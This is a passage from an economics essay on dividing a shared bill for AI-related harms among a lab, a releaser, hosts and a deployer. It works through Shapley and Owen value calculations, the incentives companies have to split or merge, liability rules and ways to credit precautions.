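The releaser and the host together add 30 to the bill. With two hosts instead of one, that cost appears once the releaser and either host have joined. The releaser completes the combination in four of the six possible orders and a host does in the other two, so the hosts together pay 10 of the 30, where the single host paid 15. A further 20 is added only once the deployer has joined too. The hosts pay for it only when the releaser and the deployer both join before either host, which happens in a sixth of the orders, so their combined share of the 20 falls from 6.67 to 3.33.

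| | Lab | Releaser | Hosts together | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 20 | 46.67 | 21.67 | 11.67 |
| Two hosts, either enough | 20 | 53.33 | 13.33 | 13.33 |
| Ten hosts, any one enough | 20 | 62.12 | 3.03 | 14.85 |
| Two hosts, both needed | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The host saves 8.33 by registering a company, and the releaser and the deployer pay for it.

Splitting works this well only for a company with no rivals. If there are two independent, interchangeable hosts, each pays 6.67, and one that split in two would pay 6.33 in total. If there are three, each pays 3.17, and one that split would pay 3.67 in total, because its two companies would bear half of the hosts' combined share instead of a third. Hosts that attackers cannot easily replace are therefore the most likely to split.

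The last row of the table shows that splitting into two companies that are both needed raises the charge. When contributors are paid instead, splitting can raise their payment. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in payments for training data. If two contributors are both necessary, each receives half. If one of them divides a dataset between two accounts, so that all three accounts are necessary, that contributor receives two thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can pay every reported identity its exact Shapley value and also prevent such gains.

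A company facing a charge would therefore rather merge with businesses that complement its own. If the host and the deployer merged, they would pay 30 instead of the 33.33 they pay separately, and the releaser would pay the difference.

Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, showed that the core and the nucleolus, like the Shapley value, are vulnerable to false names, to several participants acting as one, and to participants who hide their skills. A lab that concealed what its model can do would be hiding its skills in this sense. Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, proposed a modified Shapley value for open, anonymous environments.

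The procedure for honest reporting does not solve the problem either. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) reports that some of the most important cost-sharing procedures fail to deter false identities. It also shows that the Shapley procedure keeps a weaker property, which concerns participants' total welfare rather than what each pays. *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms* (2023) proves that no non-trivial rebate rule that treats participants symmetrically can resist both false identities and collusion.

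### Rules against splitting and merging

The simplest remedy is to treat companies under common control as one party, which puts the host back at 21.67. Burnat and Davidson do much the same with data, grouping accounts linked by evidence, calculating shares for the groups, and counting duplicated material once. In their tests with copied and nearly copied data, manipulators received 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times under the grouped version.

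The tests also show where the method would struggle. Comparing data exposes copies, but if someone splits a dataset into non-overlapping parts, only other evidence, such as identity checks, can link the accounts. A regulator would similarly need ownership records, but a host could get around these by selling half its machines to a formally independent company that it finances and controls by contract.

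Burnat and Davidson point out that splitting is no longer profitable once each extra identity costs enough. If every additional company cost the host 3 a year, it would stop at three companies, because the third saves it 3.83 and a fourth would save only 2.17. Relative to a national defence bill, registering a company usually costs far less than that, so a scheme would have to set a minimum charge per company. Small firms that had not split would also have to pay it.

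Dividing the bill among roles first, as the Owen value does, works better. The hosts then owe 21.67 together however many there are, and a business that is both host and deployer is still charged for both roles. If the hosts are interchangeable, a host that splits even pays more. With one rival, it pays half of the role's share, but if it splits in two it pays two thirds. Rival hosts could still merge to reduce their payments. Dividing the hosts' share in proportion to the volume each one runs removes that incentive too, because neither splitting nor merging changes the total volume.

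### A precaution that mostly benefits others

Suppose nobody lies or reorganises, and the host could spend 30 on precautions that would prevent every cost it helps to cause. Those costs total 50, so society would be 20 better off. But the host's own charge would fall by only 21.67, which is less than the 30 it would spend, so it declines.

The other 28.33 of the saving would go to the releaser, which would pay 21.67 less, and the deployer, which would pay 6.67 less. These two could offer the host the 8.33 it needs to break even. Three companies that know each other's costs might well agree to this, but if there were hundreds, each would prefer to let the others pay.

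Charging the host its full but-for share of 50 would solve the problem, since the host would then spend 30 to avoid the charge. But if the other three also pay their but-for shares, the regulator collects 170 for a bill of 100. As with the carbon tax on a shared tonne, any rule that recovers a joint cost exactly charges some company less than the full cost it could prevent.

Sometimes, however, the Shapley value gives a better incentive than but-for shares. Suppose two open releasers publish similar models, either of which alone would make the same patching necessary at a cost of 100, and each could make its model safe for 40. Both but-for shares are zero, so neither acts, although spending 80 in total would save 100. Under the Shapley value each pays 50, so each would rather spend 40 to make its model safe. The Shapley value gives too little incentive when companies make each other's effects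 worse, but when their effects duplicate each other it can prompt improvements that but-for shares would not.

The regulator could also recover the bill exactly by assigning each joint cost to a single company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on the legal economist Steven Shavell, who held that whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply should be liable. If the releaser would have to spend 45 to prevent the same 50, the regulator could charge the host the entire 50 and still collect only 100 in total. But the regulator would have to know who could prevent the harm most cheaply, and the releaser would lose its reason to take cheap precautions.

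Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full cost of the harm from any one liable company, but it strengthens that company's incentive to reduce risk only to the extent that the others might be unable to pay. If the victim collects everything from the host, the host can normally recover the other companies' shares from them, and it ends up paying 21.67 again. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* proposes the rule for careless deployers and users of generative AI when nobody can divide the harm, to give them more reason to invest in safeguards. It accepts that the added risk could slow smaller developers and deployers.

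A company may also pass its share of the cost on to its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) points out that a model provider made liable for accidents might easily do this by raising access fees. Some of this is useful, because it makes a risky model more expensive than a safe one. But a lab whose customers have no alternative could recover most of its charge without changing the model, while a developer that releases its model openly and has no customers could recover none.

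### An experiment on shared liability

All of these calculations assume that companies care only about money. Jacob, Lambert and Peterle (2022), in *Several liability with sequential care*, tested that assumption in a laboratory. In each pair of players, one and then the other chose how much money to invest in making an accident less likely. If the accident happened, they shared the liability, equally in some versions and unequally in others. The experimenters also varied how much money the players had, so that in some versions one player could not pay their share.

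The first players invested much more than someone who cared only about money would have. Such a player would use the advantage of going first to invest little and leave the second player to make up the difference. The second players tended to return the treatment they had received rather than choose whatever was cheapest for them. Jacob and colleagues suggest that dislike of unequal outcomes and a sense of reciprocity explain the results. They also found that an unequal division of liability could restore the first player's incentive to invest, and that first players invested too much when the second could not pay.

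The order of moves resembles an open releaser testing its model before a host decides how carefully to screen customers, so the results give some reason to hope that careful release would encourage careful hosting. But the players were individuals, each paired with one other person, whereas a company's managers answer to shareholders and a releaser may never learn which hosts its precautions helped. The finding about unequal shares may carry over more easily because it concerns the financial incentive and does not rely on goodwill.

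### Ways to restore the incentive

A regulator could give credit for verified precautions. If the host spends 30 on precautions, the rest of the bill falls from 100 to 50. The regulator can add the host's 30 to the bill and divide that 30 among the parties in the same proportions as they would have shared the 50 of costs it prevented.

| | Lab | Releaser | Host | Deployer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
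| No precaution | 20 | 46.67 | 21.67 | 11.67 | 100 |
| Host pays for the precaution alone | 20 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 80 |
| Companies share the precaution's cost | 20 | 38 | 13 | 9 | 80 |

With the cost shared, the host pays 13, or 8.67 less than if it had done nothing. It now bears the same fraction of the precaution's cost as of the harm, so it gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Together, the companies still pay exactly what was spent.

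The credit avoids the conflict between cost recovery and incentives, but only for spending that the regulator can verify. If the host passed off ordinary spending as a precaution, it would pay only 0.43 of every 1 spent, and the others would pay the rest. A successful precaution also removes some of the evidence needed to divide the costs, because nobody can observe the 50 of costs it prevented. The credit therefore suits large, visible investments, such as a new system for screening customers, better than everyday care.

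A legislature could instead require the precaution by law and use the sharing rule only for the costs that remain. It would then not need to calculate anyone's incentive. A legal duty also works for a company that could not pay its share, since a regulator can stop a release that skipped the required tests. But the same duty would apply to companies with different costs. If another host had to spend 60 on the same precaution to prevent the same 50 of harm, the requirement would waste 10. Duties therefore make most sense for precautions that are cheap for nearly everyone.

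The last option is a charge on top of the company's share, with the proceeds kept apart from the defence bill. The host would owe 21.67 towards the bill and a further 28.33 as long as it took no precautions, bringing its total to the full 50. The extra charges on all four companies would total 70. Returning that money in proportion to what each had paid would undo much of the effect, so the regulator would do better to spend it on something like AI oversight, one of the purposes that Faivre and Cen give for taxing AI.

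Faivre and Cen also show why it matters what such a charge is based on. A tax on a data centre's electricity use encourages it to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves encourages steadier demand. Similarly, a charge on all the computing a host sells would only shrink its business, but a charge on computing sold to customers whose identity it has not checked would give it a reason to check. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move to places with lower taxes. A host can relocate more easily than a hospital can.

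The extra charge relies on the same uncertain estimates as the shares, but it can still work when the errors are larger. A regulator that estimated the host's 50 at 35 would divide the bill badly, but a host facing a total charge of 35 would still spend the 30.
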